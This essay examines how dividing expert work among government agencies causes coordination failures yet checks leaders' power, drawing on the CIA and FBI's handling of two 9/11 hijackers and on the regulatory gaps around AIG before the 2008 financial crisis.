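# Siloed agencies: coordination failures and the check that dispersed expertise provides

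## Why governments divide expert work among agencies

Modern governments divide expert work among many agencies, each with its own staff, statutes and field of knowledge. Food safety in the United States is a typical case. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) counted fifteen federal agencies involved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set standards for almost all food except meat, poultry and processed egg products, which belonged to the Department of Agriculture (USDA). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited pesticide residue on crops. The Department of Homeland Security assessed the food supply's vulnerability and planned emergency responses, while a fisheries service in the Department of Commerce inspected seafood for firms that chose to pay for inspection. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes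 for Congress, reviewed the system in 2008 and found inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination and inefficient use of resources.

Expertise is dispersed when separate specialist bodies each hold part of the knowledge and authority that government needs. Anyone who has dealt with two offices over one problem knows the drawbacks. Reformers less often mention that a leader who wants to carry out a harmful plan may need many of these bodies to cooperate.

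### Why lawmakers divide authority

The most obvious reason to divide expert work is that different tasks require different skills. Inspecting a slaughterhouse takes different training from judging a pesticide's toxicity, so a legislature that wants both done well has reason to assign them to separate agencies. Freeman and Rossi acknowledge that some members of Congress think this way and accept some waste and conflict in order to get several expert views. Freeman and Rossi also describe motives that have less to do with the public interest.

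Each congressional committee oversees particular agencies, and its members gain when those agencies gain. In 2009 Collin Peterson, who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, insisted that the USDA rather than the EPA should decide what farmers could count as "offsets" in a proposed market for carbon emissions. When agencies share responsibility, a member of Congress can also take credit for popular decisions and blame an agency that other members oversee for the rest.

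Lawmakers may also divide a job between agencies because it is the only arrangement they can all accept. Freeman and Rossi illustrate this with a model adapted from Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, in which the House, the Senate and the President bargain over emission standards for cars. They care about how strictly the rules protect the environment and how far the rules shield established manufacturers. Each has a different ideal mix and will accept only a result it prefers to existing law, which leaves a limited zone of agreement. The EPA, acting alone, would choose a policy outside that zone, the one nearest its own ideal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acting alone, would miss the zone in another direction. If the two agencies share the job, a compromise between them may fall inside it. The model explains why lawmakers might choose two agencies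 at the outset, but it does not predict that the agencies will settle where the lawmakers hoped.

Governments also divide work because they distrust a single agency. An industry must spend more to win over two regulators than one. A second agency may also catch what the first missed. If the office that oversees offshore drilling neglects its safety rules, for example, a Coast Guard inspection of the rig may still find the problem. Agencies that monitor each other save Congress some oversight work. Congress may also divide authority to keep it from the President, since bringing divided powers together takes a good deal of White House time and staff.

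Some divisions arise without anyone choosing them, as Congress legislates piecemeal over decades and courts interpret its laws. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act allows the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases, which created a possible overlap with NHTSA, which already regulated fuel economy. Many such steps may produce a system that no legislator would vote for as a whole. It tends to last anyway, because committees, agencies and the groups they serve each defend their own part of it.

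### Shared space and the case against merging

Freeman and Rossi call these arrangements "shared regulatory space" rather than "redundant", the word scholars often use, because the agencies seldom do literally the same job. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work, later adopted their term. It covers overlap, where two or more agencies have authority over the same matter, as the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission do in enforcing antitrust law. It also covers closely related tasks, such as the division of foods between the FDA and the USDA, and cases where agencies with very different missions work in the same area. For example, border patrol depends on the managers of parks, forests and other public land, who control most of the territory along the border. Finally, it covers projects that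 cannot go ahead until every agency concerned has agreed.

An obvious remedy is to place the tasks of several agencies under one body or one head. Freeman and Rossi accept this in some cases, and cite thirty-four areas of possible duplication that the GAO had listed for Congress, but they doubt it as a general cure. Congress rarely agrees to a merger, and a President cannot carry out a large one alone. Even a completed merger, they argue, only moves the coordination problem inside one agency. The divisions of a large department still have their own staffs, files and priorities, and somebody must still get them to work together. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed parts of more than forty agencies, but disputes over jurisdiction in drug and immigration enforcement continued.

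This argument shows that merging agencies is not enough to produce coordination, but it leaves open how much merging helps. The head of a merged body can order two divisions to settle a dispute, whereas one independent agency cannot order another to do so. But as the legal scholar Jacob Gersen observed, there are plenty of lackadaisical supervisors, so it is less certain that the head will use this power.

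Freeman and Rossi would rather keep the agencies and require them to consult, sign agreements and write rules together. The EPA and the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, resolved their overlap in car regulation this way, at least for a time, by issuing joint standards for greenhouse gases and fuel efficiency. ACUS notes that a White House office received credit for bringing them together. Freeman had worked in the White House on several of the initiatives the article describes, so the article is partly an insider's account of what coordination can do.

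### What the word "fragmented" leaves unclear

Critics who call a system fragmented may mean that too many agencies work on a problem, that the agencies duplicate one another's work, or that they do not communicate. Camacho and Glicksman (2014) treat these as three separate dimensions in *Functional Government in 3-D*, and argue that reformers who confuse them choose the wrong remedy.

Authority may be centralised or decentralised, depending on which level of government holds it and how many bodies hold it at that level. Strictly, "fragmentation" refers only to this distribution of authority.

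When two or more bodies have authority, their tasks may overlap or be distinct. Under Camacho and Glicksman's narrow test, two agencies overlap only if they perform the same function on the same subject. If one agency sets a pollution standard and another applies it to individual permits, they share a subject but perform different functions, so their authority is distinct.

Agencies may also act independently or in coordination, whether or not their tasks overlap. Suppose one agency controls asbestos from factory chimneys and another controls asbestos in brake linings. They could agree on a single acceptable level of health risk, share research but decide separately what risk to allow, or ignore each other.

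A 2012 proposal illustrates the confusion. President Obama asked Congress to combine six business and trade agencies into a new department because small firms faced duplication and poor coordination. Both complaints were about how the agencies related to each other, but the proposal changed how many there were. The new department was to have four divisions, whose responsibilities also seemed to overlap. Without merging the agencies, Congress could have reduced the duplication by giving each one a distinct task, or improved the coordination by requiring them to work together.

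The best arrangement may also differ by function. Camacho and Glicksman suggest that governments gain most from pooling when they collect and distribute information, and most from independence when they analyse it, because separate analysts may read the same data differently. They interpret the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as following this pattern, since agencies were to share intelligence but continue to analyse it in competition with one another. Their generalisation is preliminary, and they offer no measurements to support it. If it is right, a government can improve how agencies share information without giving up independent analysis.

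### Four ways in which division fails

An agency may fail to pass on information that another needs because a rule forbids sharing, because nobody realises that the information matters elsewhere, or because staff guard what they have. A silo is a body, or a unit within one, whose information does not reach others who need it. Merging agencies does not necessarily remove silos, since units within the merged agency can still be silos.

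A regulatory gap is a risk or activity that no agency has both the duty and the power to supervise. Some gaps are written into statute. American financial regulation, for example, assigned different sectors to different agencies and left certain nonbank firms with no regulator. Other gaps appear where several agencies could act but none has to. William Buzbee, a legal scholar whose work Camacho and Glicksman summarise, calls this a "regulatory commons". Learning enough to regulate takes considerable resources and brings little credit, and each agency can assume or hope that another is dealing with the matter. Adding agencies may therefore reduce supervision, but it may also increase it if one agency steps in when another neglects its work. The outcome depends on the incentives and history of the particular regulators.

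A turf war is a dispute between agencies over who controls a task, a case or a body of information. It usually starts because their responsibilities overlap or are unclearly divided. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission both claimed authority over futures contracts on securities. Agencies can also compete for firms when firms can choose their regulator. In charter shopping, a firm chooses its legal form to come under the agency it prefers, which gives agencies funded by fees a motive to be lenient.

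The remaining failure is delay at consent points, the steps at which a plan fails unless a particular body agrees or cooperates. An electric power line across federal land may need approval from many regulators and land managers, any one of which can block it. In 2009 nine federal agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on where such lines could go, after the President's staff had brought them together to negotiate.

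Remedies for some of these failures worsen others. A legislature that closes a gap by giving two agencies the same power risks a turf war. If it then requires each agency to get the other's agreement, it adds to the delay.

### Two ways in which division restrains power

A consent requirement that delays a useful power line could also delay an abuse. A check is one body's power to stop, delay, expose or contradict what another wants to do. Dispersed expertise provides two kinds of check.

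Dividing expert work among agencies can check a leader in two ways. When a leader needs an agency's legal authority, trained staff or files, the agency can block the leader's plan by withholding them or slow it by delaying. An agency with its own experts can also say that the leader's facts are wrong, which it can do without a veto as long as others will listen.

In practice, one agency's advice to another can become close to binding. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency whose project may jeopardise a protected species must consult one of two wildlife services, which issues a written opinion. The opinion is formally advice, but an agency that disregards it must explain why and risks penalties if the agency turns out to be wrong. The Supreme Court has recognised that the opinion has a "powerful coercive effect".

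Each kind of check has a weakness. Refusing to cooperate achieves little if the leader can replace the people who refuse. Experts who rely on the same sources and reason in the same way tend to make mistakes on the same cases (correlated errors), so a second judgement from them adds little. Camacho and Glicksman attribute this sort of groupthink to close coordination and recommend some independence to protect against it.

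Requiring several agencies to consent guards against harmful action, but it does nothing to prevent harmful inaction and can make it easier. An industry that wants to block a new regulation needs to win over only one agency if that agency has a veto. Blocking it is much harder if several agencies can each regulate without the others, so dispersing authority in this way guards against neglect.

Officials' accounts suggest that power is widely spread in ordinary times. *The Diffuse Executive* (Bernstein and Rodríguez, 2023) draws on interviews with thirty-nine current and former administrators from eleven American agencies, both political appointees and career staff. It challenges the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the President should have full authority over what every official does. The administrators seldom knew what the President wanted on a specific question, and thought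 that on many questions he probably had no view. A typical policy decision involved dozens of people with different training, from every level of an agency, as well as other agencies and members of Congress. Career staff contributed long memory and knowledge of the statutes, and lawyers often made appointees change a policy to give it a sound legal basis. The main exception was the rules under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which the President's staff supervised closely. Even there, they mostly set the timetable and tested the agency's reasons against likely lawsuits.

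These interviews show that a President depends on a great many people who exercise their own judgement. They are weaker evidence that those people would obstruct a harmful order. The sample is small, the officials were describing their own work, and that work was mostly routine rule-making in which nobody had asked them to do anything scandalous. Bernstein and Rodríguez also favour diffusion on democratic grounds, and they acknowledge that stronger presidential powers of dismissal could reduce it.

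Most of these checks were by-products of dividing the work. Congress wanted agencies that could competently inspect meat and evaluate pesticides, and in creating them it also created bodies able to contradict a President. Some checks were deliberate. One agency writes and enforces American workplace safety standards, for instance, and a separate commission hears the cases against employers, so that the same body does not both prosecute and judge. Legislators have also split authority to make regulators harder to capture. But where a check arose by accident, no statute names it as a purpose, and a reformer adding up the savings from a merger can easily overlook it.

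### The general delegate

Instead of dispersing expertise, a government could rely on a general delegate, a single agency, human or artificial, that it trusts to act across all fields of expertise. This could be a ministry that had absorbed all the others or an AI system able to do every agency's work. A general delegate would have no other agencies to quarrel with and no outside approvals to wait for, and if its own parts shared what they knew, information would reach whoever needed it. But a leader would have only one agency to persuade, and the public would have only one expert opinion.

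Whether a single agency would coordinate well enough to justify losing the check that separate agencies provide depends on the details of particular cases. Where separate agencies failed, the cause may have been the division between them, or a bad law or bad judgement that a single agency would have shared. After a merger, the old failures may have ended or continued inside the new agency. When a rival agency refused to go along with something harmful, it matters whether being separate gave it the power to refuse, and whether anyone listened.

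## September 11: what the CIA and the FBI knew and did not pass on

The attacks of September 11, 2001 are probably the best-known case of American agencies separately holding information that they might have used together. Nineteen al Qaeda members hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were among the five who crashed one of the planes into the Pentagon. CIA officers had known since January 2000 that Mihdhar was a suspected al Qaeda operative with a US visa, and two CIA offices had reported in March 2000 that Hazmi had flown to the United States. The FBI, which could have looked for both men inside the country, did not learn these facts until late August 2001.

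Several agencies divided the work by place and method. The CIA collected intelligence abroad, and the FBI investigated crimes and threats at home. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted communications. The State Department issued visas and kept a watchlist of suspected terrorists, and the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) controlled entry at the border.

Much of what follows comes from two official inquiries. *The System Was Blinking Red* is a chapter of the report by the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan body that Congress set up to investigate the attacks. *Two September 11 Hijackers*, by the Justice Department's Office of Inspector General, examines the FBI's part. The Inspector General's office had no authority over the CIA and relied on the agency to produce documents, and many witnesses said they remembered little. Both inquiries use invented first names for junior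 staff.

### January to March 2000: a visa and a flight to Los Angeles

In late 1999 NSA analysts studying communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East learned that several members of an "operational cadre", including men called Khalid and Nawaf, would travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. The NSA sent this to the CIA, to FBI headquarters and to the FBI's New York and Washington offices. The NSA's own database held enough information to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al-Hazmi. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) explains that NSA staff thought their job was to answer requests, and nobody asked them to identify Nawaf. With the full name, an officer could have checked with the State Department, which had issued Hazmi a visa in Jeddah at almost the same time as Khalid al-Mihdhar's.

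CIA officers identified Khalid al-Mihdhar and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a multiple-entry US visa. "Dwight", an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit, read the CIA cables about the visa within hours. He drafted a message giving FBI headquarters and the New York office the details, including that Mihdhar had named New York as his destination. That afternoon a CIA desk officer, "Michelle", added a note asking him to hold off for now, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief, "John". In mid-January Dwight asked John whether he should rewrite the draft. The CIA could find no reply, and nobody sent the message.

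Everyone involved told investigators that they did not remember the message, and the Justice Department's inspector general could not establish why it was held. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) suggests that the message was in the wrong format or needed editing. A supervisor might well hold a message for either reason, but neither inquiry cites a document recording that this happened.

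About three hours after adding her note, Michelle told several CIA stations by cable that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. Anyone who read the cable had reason to think that nobody still needed to send them. She could not later say who had told her that the documents had been passed on. The Justice Department's inspector general found no trace of them in FBI records and concluded that the FBI had not received the visa information. The CIA Office of Inspector General could not confirm whether it had. A CIA officer working at FBI headquarters briefed two FBI supervisors on the Malaysia meeting. He wrote down exactly what he had told them in case the FBI complained later, and his record does not mention a visa.

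On January 8 Mihdhar, Hazmi and a companion flew from Malaysia to Bangkok. Officials there learned of it too late to follow the men, and on January 15 Mihdhar and Hazmi flew on to Los Angeles. In early March the CIA's Bangkok station reported Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. The desk officer who had followed the case had moved to other work, and none of the FBI staff on loan to the CIA opened the cable. Another CIA office replied that it had read the report "with interest", but nobody told the FBI or put Hazmi on the watchlist.

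The CIA Office of Inspector General counted 50 to 60 people who read at least one of six cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi's travel between January and March 2000. They included officers on loan from the FBI and the NSA, although most accounts describe them as CIA officers. Some had read only one cable, and the FBI staff said that they often skimmed, so fewer than 50 may have known the whole story. Still, the information circulated widely inside the CIA without anyone acting on it. In December 1999 the agency's Counterterrorist Center had reminded every field office of its duty to nominate suspected terrorists for the watchlist, but nobody nominated either man until August 2001. The Inspector General's office blamed overwork, unclear responsibilities and poor management, and concluded that the CIA had no functioning watchlisting programme.

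Four FBI employees were working in the Bin Laden unit in January 2000, and each of them opened Dwight's draft or a cable that mentioned the visa. CIA rules forbade them to pass CIA information to the FBI without permission, even by telephone. Their FBI supervisors had also told some of them little about what they were there to do. Between July 1999 and the attacks, the unit sent out more than 1,000 messages of the kind Dwight had drafted, most of them to the FBI.

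The two men settled in San Diego under their own names, and Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. In May 2000 they rented rooms from an FBI informant. The informant's handler later said that he had heard only the lodgers' first names and had not tried to learn their surnames. Without the CIA's information, he had no particular reason to. Mihdhar left the country in June, and Hazmi left San Diego in December.

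### January 2001: a photograph from Malaysia

In October 2000 al Qaeda bombers attacked the USS *Cole*, an American destroyer refuelling in Yemen, and killed seventeen sailors. The FBI's New York office led the investigation, and its agents particularly wanted a man known as Khallad, who they believed had directed the attack. In early January 2001 a CIA officer showed photographs from the Malaysia meeting to an informant the CIA and the FBI shared. The informant was 90 per cent sure that one of the men was Khallad. This linked Mihdhar, who had been at the same meeting, to the *Cole*.

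The FBI agent responsible for the informant did not speak his languages, and the CIA officer usually did not translate during interviews. The agent relied on the reports that the CIA distributed to other agencies. The identification appeared only in an internal CIA cable, which the agent could not see. The Commission treats this as an example of how information can fail to pass between colleagues on good terms. CIA leaders later told Congress that the FBI had known of the identification from the beginning, but both inquiries checked the documents and concluded that it had not.

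The informant had also misidentified the man in the photograph as Khallad. After the attacks, investigators established that the man was Hazmi, according to the Justice Department's inspector general. Khallad had been at the meeting, but he appeared in a different picture that nobody had shown the informant. If the CIA had passed on the identification, the FBI would have correctly concluded that Khallad was at the meeting, even though the identification was mistaken.

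### The wall between intelligence and criminal investigators

A barrier known as "the wall" also divided the FBI internally. In the mid-1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed how the FBI and other agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and political protesters in the name of national security. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping a suspected foreign agent inside the United States. The government had to show probable cause that the target was an agent of a foreign power, whereas an ordinary warrant requires evidence of a crime. Prosecutors could therefore have used FISA orders to avoid the stricter rules of criminal law, so judges and Justice Department lawyers came to insist that intelligence be the primary purpose of the surveillance.

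In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures that allowed, and in some cases required, intelligence investigators to share information with prosecutors, but barred prosecutors from directing or controlling an intelligence investigation. Officials soon applied the procedures more strictly than they were written. Many FBI agents came to believe that they could not share intelligence even with criminal investigators in their own office.

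Later additions made the rules harder to follow. After the FISA court learned of many errors in the government's applications, it required FBI staff who read material from this surveillance to sign a statement acknowledging that they needed the court's approval to pass the material to criminal investigators. The NSA could not quickly tell which of its reports drew on such material, so it put a restriction on all its counterterrorism reports to the FBI. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, anyone who wanted to pass a report to a criminal investigator had to ask the NSA, which took an average of one to five business days to answer.

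The wall was thus a silo that officials had built deliberately to protect people from surveillance that evaded the criminal law. Congress lowered it in October 2001 through the USA PATRIOT Act, which required only that intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. Attorney General John Ashcroft issued looser procedures in March 2002. The FISA court tried to keep some of the old limits, but a special appeals court overruled it that November.

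### May to September 2001: the New York meeting and the search

In May 2001, John, the former deputy chief of the Bin Laden unit, was on loan to FBI headquarters. Worried by a surge in reports of planned attacks, he went back to the old cables and saw Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. He feared an attack in Southeast Asia and did not raise the link to the United States with his FBI colleagues. He gave three of the Malaysia photographs to "Jane", an FBI headquarters analyst working on the *Cole* case.

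Jane took them to a meeting with the New York *Cole* agents on June 11. "Dave", a CIA analyst, and "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, came too. (The Justice Department's account calls Jane "Donna" and Dave "Peter".) The agents knew the *Cole* case best but had never heard of the Malaysia meeting. According to the Commission, Dave knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad. He later explained that a CIA analyst had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed that he would have volunteered anything useful. In psychology experiments, groups also often fail to discuss facts that only one member knows.

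Jane had also found the NSA reports linking Mihdhar to the suspected terrorist facility, which the agents would have recognised from an earlier investigation. She did not mention the reports because of the NSA's restriction, although the NSA had sent them to the New York office about eighteen months earlier. One agent remembered a bitter argument about the wall, but Jane, Dave and Mary remembered a calm meeting. Jane said her later conversations with the agents became heated. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

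On July 13 John found the cable about Khallad and asked CIA managers whether they could send the information to the FBI. The Justice Department's inspector general found no sign that they did so before August 30. Mary had meanwhile begun to review the Malaysia files in her spare time, at John's request. She found a cable about Mihdhar's visa on July 24 and the report of Hazmi's flight on August 21. The next day the INS told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country on July 4. Mihdhar and Hazmi were both on the watchlist by August 24.

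From this point the FBI had what it needed to begin a search, and the remaining obstacles were inside the bureau. Jane drafted a request to the New York office on August 23 and sent it on August 28. She marked it "routine", which gave the office thirty days to respond. When an agent investigating the *Cole* bombing asked to help, she told him that the wall kept criminal investigators out of the search and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand.

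The Commission concluded that Jane had misunderstood the rules. Because the FBI wanted Mihdhar in connection with the *Cole* bombing, the agent could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing criminal case. The NSA had also approved giving the agent its information. Instead, the FBI gave the search to a single intelligence agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and the hotel that Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On September 11 he sent a request to the FBI's Los Angeles office.

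### Phoenix and Minneapolis

Two other warnings that summer stalled largely inside the FBI. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix sent a memo to headquarters and to two agents in New York, warning that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended that the FBI compile a list of the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with the intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants. Nobody acted on his recommendations, and the headquarters managers he had addressed did not see the memo until after the attacks. He had been thinking of bombs on aircraft rather than suicide pilots, and the Commission did not believe that a prompt response would have uncovered the plot.

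In August the FBI's Minneapolis office investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747 although he knew little about flying. INS officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The Minneapolis agents wanted to search his laptop, but both they and FBI headquarters doubted the evidence was enough for a criminal warrant. The agents asked instead for a FISA warrant, which required linking him to a foreign power. French officials connected him to a Chechen rebel leader, but headquarters decided that this was not enough and refused to apply for the warrant.

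Other agencies did learn of the case. The Minneapolis agent contacted the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, and on August 24 the CIA described Moussaoui to its London and Paris stations as a possible "suicide hijacker". George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, had heard about the arrest the day before. He regarded it as the FBI's case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. The FBI's acting director did not learn of the arrest until September 11. FBI headquarters sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a summary that omitted the agent's suspicion of a hijacking, and it forbade Minneapolis to send a fuller report. The Minneapolis supervisor then sent the agent to the local FAA office to explain in person, but the FAA seems to have done nothing.

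### Which failures came from the division

The Commission listed ten missed opportunities. The table sorts them, with some judgement, by where the information or the work stopped. Only the failures between agencies are clear evidence against dispersing expertise.

| Date | Missed opportunity | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Telling the FBI about Mihdhar's visa, and watchlisting him | Between agencies |
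| January 2000 | Planning to follow the men beyond Malaysia | Inside the CIA |
| March 2000 | Telling the FBI about Hazmi's flight, and watchlisting him | Both: nobody at the CIA acted on the cable, so no other agency heard |
| January 2001 | Telling the FBI that an informant had identified Khallad | Between agencies |
| May 2001 | Telling the FBI what John had found in the old cables | Between agencies |
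| June 2001 | Giving the *Cole* agents the full story of the Malaysia meeting | Both: the CIA withheld some facts and FBI headquarters others |
| August 2001 | Making the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi urgent | Inside the FBI |
| August 2001 | Recognising the importance of Moussaoui's arrest | Mostly inside the FBI |
| August 2001 | Connecting reports about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed | Inside the CIA |
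| August 2001 | Connecting Mihdhar, Hazmi and Moussaoui to the summer's warnings | Both |

By this count, the agencies missed three opportunities because of failures between them, four because of failures within a single agency, and three because of both. Most of the early failures, which happened when there was still time to investigate, were between agencies.

An agency can create silos within itself, as the CIA did in handling reports about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks. In spring 2001 CIA staff were analysing reports about an unidentified plotter called "Mukhtar". On August 28 the Bin Laden unit received a cable giving Mukhtar as Mohammed's nickname, but nobody connected it with the earlier reports. The Counterterrorist Center had given responsibility for Mohammed to a branch that tracked fugitives and did no analysis. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that the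 Center's managers had reinforced the separation between the units that dealt with him.

The ten opportunities concern particular people. They leave out a wider gap in responsibility, which is the clearest example of how the division between agencies itself left the country exposed. The foreign intelligence agencies watched for attacks on Americans abroad, and the domestic agencies waited for evidence of terrorist cells already in the country. The Commission wrote, "No one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets." On July 5, 2001, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, Richard Clarke, called in officials from the INS, the FAA, Customs and other agencies to hear about the threat. Nobody asked them what they planned to do. An INS official asked for a summary to send to field offices but never received one. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, and her deputy did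 not think that coordinating domestic agencies was their job.

### The Commission's diagnosis and its critics

The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team. When it asked who had been responsible for managing the Mihdhar case, the head of CIA operations replied that everyone involved had been, while the director of the CIA's al Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what others did. To achieve "unity of effort", the Commission proposed a national centre for joint counterterrorism planning and a single director over the intelligence agencies, but it did not propose merging the CIA with the FBI. Its proposals led to a reorganisation in 2004.

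Some of the Commission's evidence suggests that new authority might not have been enough. In December 1998 Tenet wrote in a memorandum that "We are at war" with al Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The head of the NSA thought it applied only to the CIA, and CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies. Tenet had limited control over those agencies, but he could move some money and staff between them. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that he transferred funds to the CIA six times in the five years before the attacks, but never for a programme against bin Laden or al Qaeda. This supports Gersen's doubt that a supervisor with the power to coordinate will necessarily use it.

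The agencies had also worked together well for a few weeks without any reorganisation. In December 1999 the police in Jordan arrested sixteen suspected terrorists, and a US customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. The agencies then shared information freely, even with local police and airport managers. The Commission attributes this to public alarm and news coverage. But Dwight's message stalled in early January 2000, during the same period, so shared alarm did not reliably get a particular fact from one agency to another.

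The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Spying Blind* (2007) that the CIA and the FBI failed to adapt after the Cold War because of their structures, their cultures and the behaviour they rewarded. Several official studies urged reform in the 1990s, but most of their recommendations were never carried out. In her view, the people who missed the clues were mostly doing what their agencies had trained them to do and rewarded them for. Her explanation covers failures within agencies as well as between them. It fits the CIA desk officer who moved on when the trail went cold and the FBI office that treated Mihdhar as a routine lead. It also supports merging agencies less than the Commission's diagnosis might seem to, since a merged agency could keep the same habits.

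Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, was more sceptical. In *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he argued that such attacks are very hard to predict and that the clues stood out only once people knew what had happened. He expected centralisation to add layers for information to pass through and to reduce useful competition between agencies. Paul Pillar, a former deputy head of the Counterterrorist Center, argued in *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011) that the Commission had understated how well intelligence officers understood the threat. He thought reorganisation did more to satisfy public demand for a remedy than to address the causes. Pillar had a personal stake, because the Commission had quoted his warning, from shortly before the attacks, against redefining counterterrorism as a task of dealing with "catastrophic" terrorism.

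CIA officials also objected to their inspector general's findings. In the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report*, they said that he had used cables and e-mails selectively and that they had found serious faults in almost every charge they had been able to check. The officials were defending themselves, but they at first had only ten days to reply to an investigation that had taken years.

Criticism over the general warnings of summer 2001 is open to the objection of hindsight, because those warnings seldom gave a time, place or method and mostly concerned targets overseas. The objection is weaker for the visa, because Dwight saw at the time that the FBI should know about it. The two FBI supervisors who heard about the Malaysia meeting also said they would have recognised the importance of a visa at once.

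### What a single agency would probably have caught

A single agency with one set of files would most likely have noticed the connection between Mihdhar and the *Cole*. The New York agents were looking for Khallad and asking for everything the shared informant knew about him. If they could have read the internal cable of January 2001, they would probably have asked who else was at the Malaysia meeting and found the visa and the flight to Los Angeles. That would have given them about five months before Mihdhar applied for his new visa. A single agency might also have made someone responsible for foreign threats to domestic targets.

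It is less clear that a single agency would have done better in early 2000, when dozens of people in the CIA had the travel information and did nothing with it. A merger also would not have removed the wall, which separated two kinds of investigation within the FBI. Congress would have had even more reason to want such a barrier in an agency that both spied abroad and made arrests at home.

Finding the two men might not have stopped the attacks. The Commission believed that the FBI could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and that detaining them could have derailed the plan. But it doubted that watchlisting alone would have done so, because neither man was one of the pilots and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. The CIA Office of Inspector General likewise found no single failure that, if corrected, would have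 let the agencies predict or prevent the attacks.

A merger could also have made the Moussaoui case worse. When FBI headquarters doubted the Minneapolis agents, the agents could still share their suspicions with the CIA, whose officers took the possibility of a suicide hijacking seriously enough to warn their stations abroad. In a single agency, the officials who rejected the Minneapolis request might have been in charge of those officers too.

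## The 2008 crisis: American regulators and the gaps between them

In 2007 and 2008, American house prices fell, and many people with weak credit stopped repaying their "subprime" mortgages. Banks had bundled these loans into securities and sold them to institutions around the world, which then shared the losses. On September 15, 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The next day the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurance company American International Group (AIG).

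Critics of the financial regulators complained that nobody had supervised the riskiest business, or that the firms doing it had picked a weak supervisor, whereas critics of the CIA and the FBI had complained mainly that the agencies kept information from each other. GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2009) describes a system of almost a dozen federal agencies and hundreds of state ones, which had developed over 150 years, largely in response to earlier crises. The table gives the main divisions.

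| Firm or product | Main supervisors before the crisis |
|---|---|
| National banks | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) |
| State-chartered banks | The state's banking department, together with the Fed or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) |
| Thrifts (savings banks that mostly make home loans) and most companies that owned them | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) |
| Investment banks | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but for the largest groups as a whole only under a voluntary programme |
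| Insurers | State insurance departments |
| Derivatives traded on exchanges | Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) or SEC |
| Derivatives that two parties negotiated privately | For most contracts, no agency |

(A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or the fate of a loan.)

In 2009 Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the crisis. Its majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that failures of regulation and supervision had been widespread, as Rusch summarises in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. According to R Street (2016), a think tank, three Republican appointees dissented, saying the causes were many and interacting, and a fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, thought the government had intervened too much rather than too little.

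### AIG and the contracts that nobody regulated

AIG had nearly $1 trillion in assets at the end of 2007 and operated in more than 130 countries. Insurance brought in over 90 per cent of its revenue, but its best-known losses came from its subsidiary AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps and ran much of its business from London.

A credit default swap is much like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays the seller a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. The swaps that damaged AIG covered securities made from pools of other debts, many of them subprime mortgages. Each pool paid its investors in order of rank, so losses fell first on the lowest rank and reached the top one only after wiping out those below. AIG Financial Products insured the top rank. Its managers expected never to pay a claim and made almost no trades that would offset the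 losses if they were wrong. *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* (Peirce, 2014) reports that these swaps covered securities worth $78.2 billion at the end of 2007.

The immediate danger was a fall in the market price of the insured securities, which allowed the buyers to demand cash from AIG as security even if the top rank had not yet lost anything. Peirce reports that executives at the parent company did not know that the demands depended on market prices. Goldman Sachs made the first demand, for $1.8 billion, in July 2007. A year later AIG Financial Products had handed over $16.5 billion. On September 15, 2008, the credit rating agencies downgraded AIG. The company expected the downgrade to bring demands for at least another $20 billion, and it could not raise the money. The government took a stake of almost 80 per cent in return for its loan, and it eventually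 committed more than $180 billion to the company.

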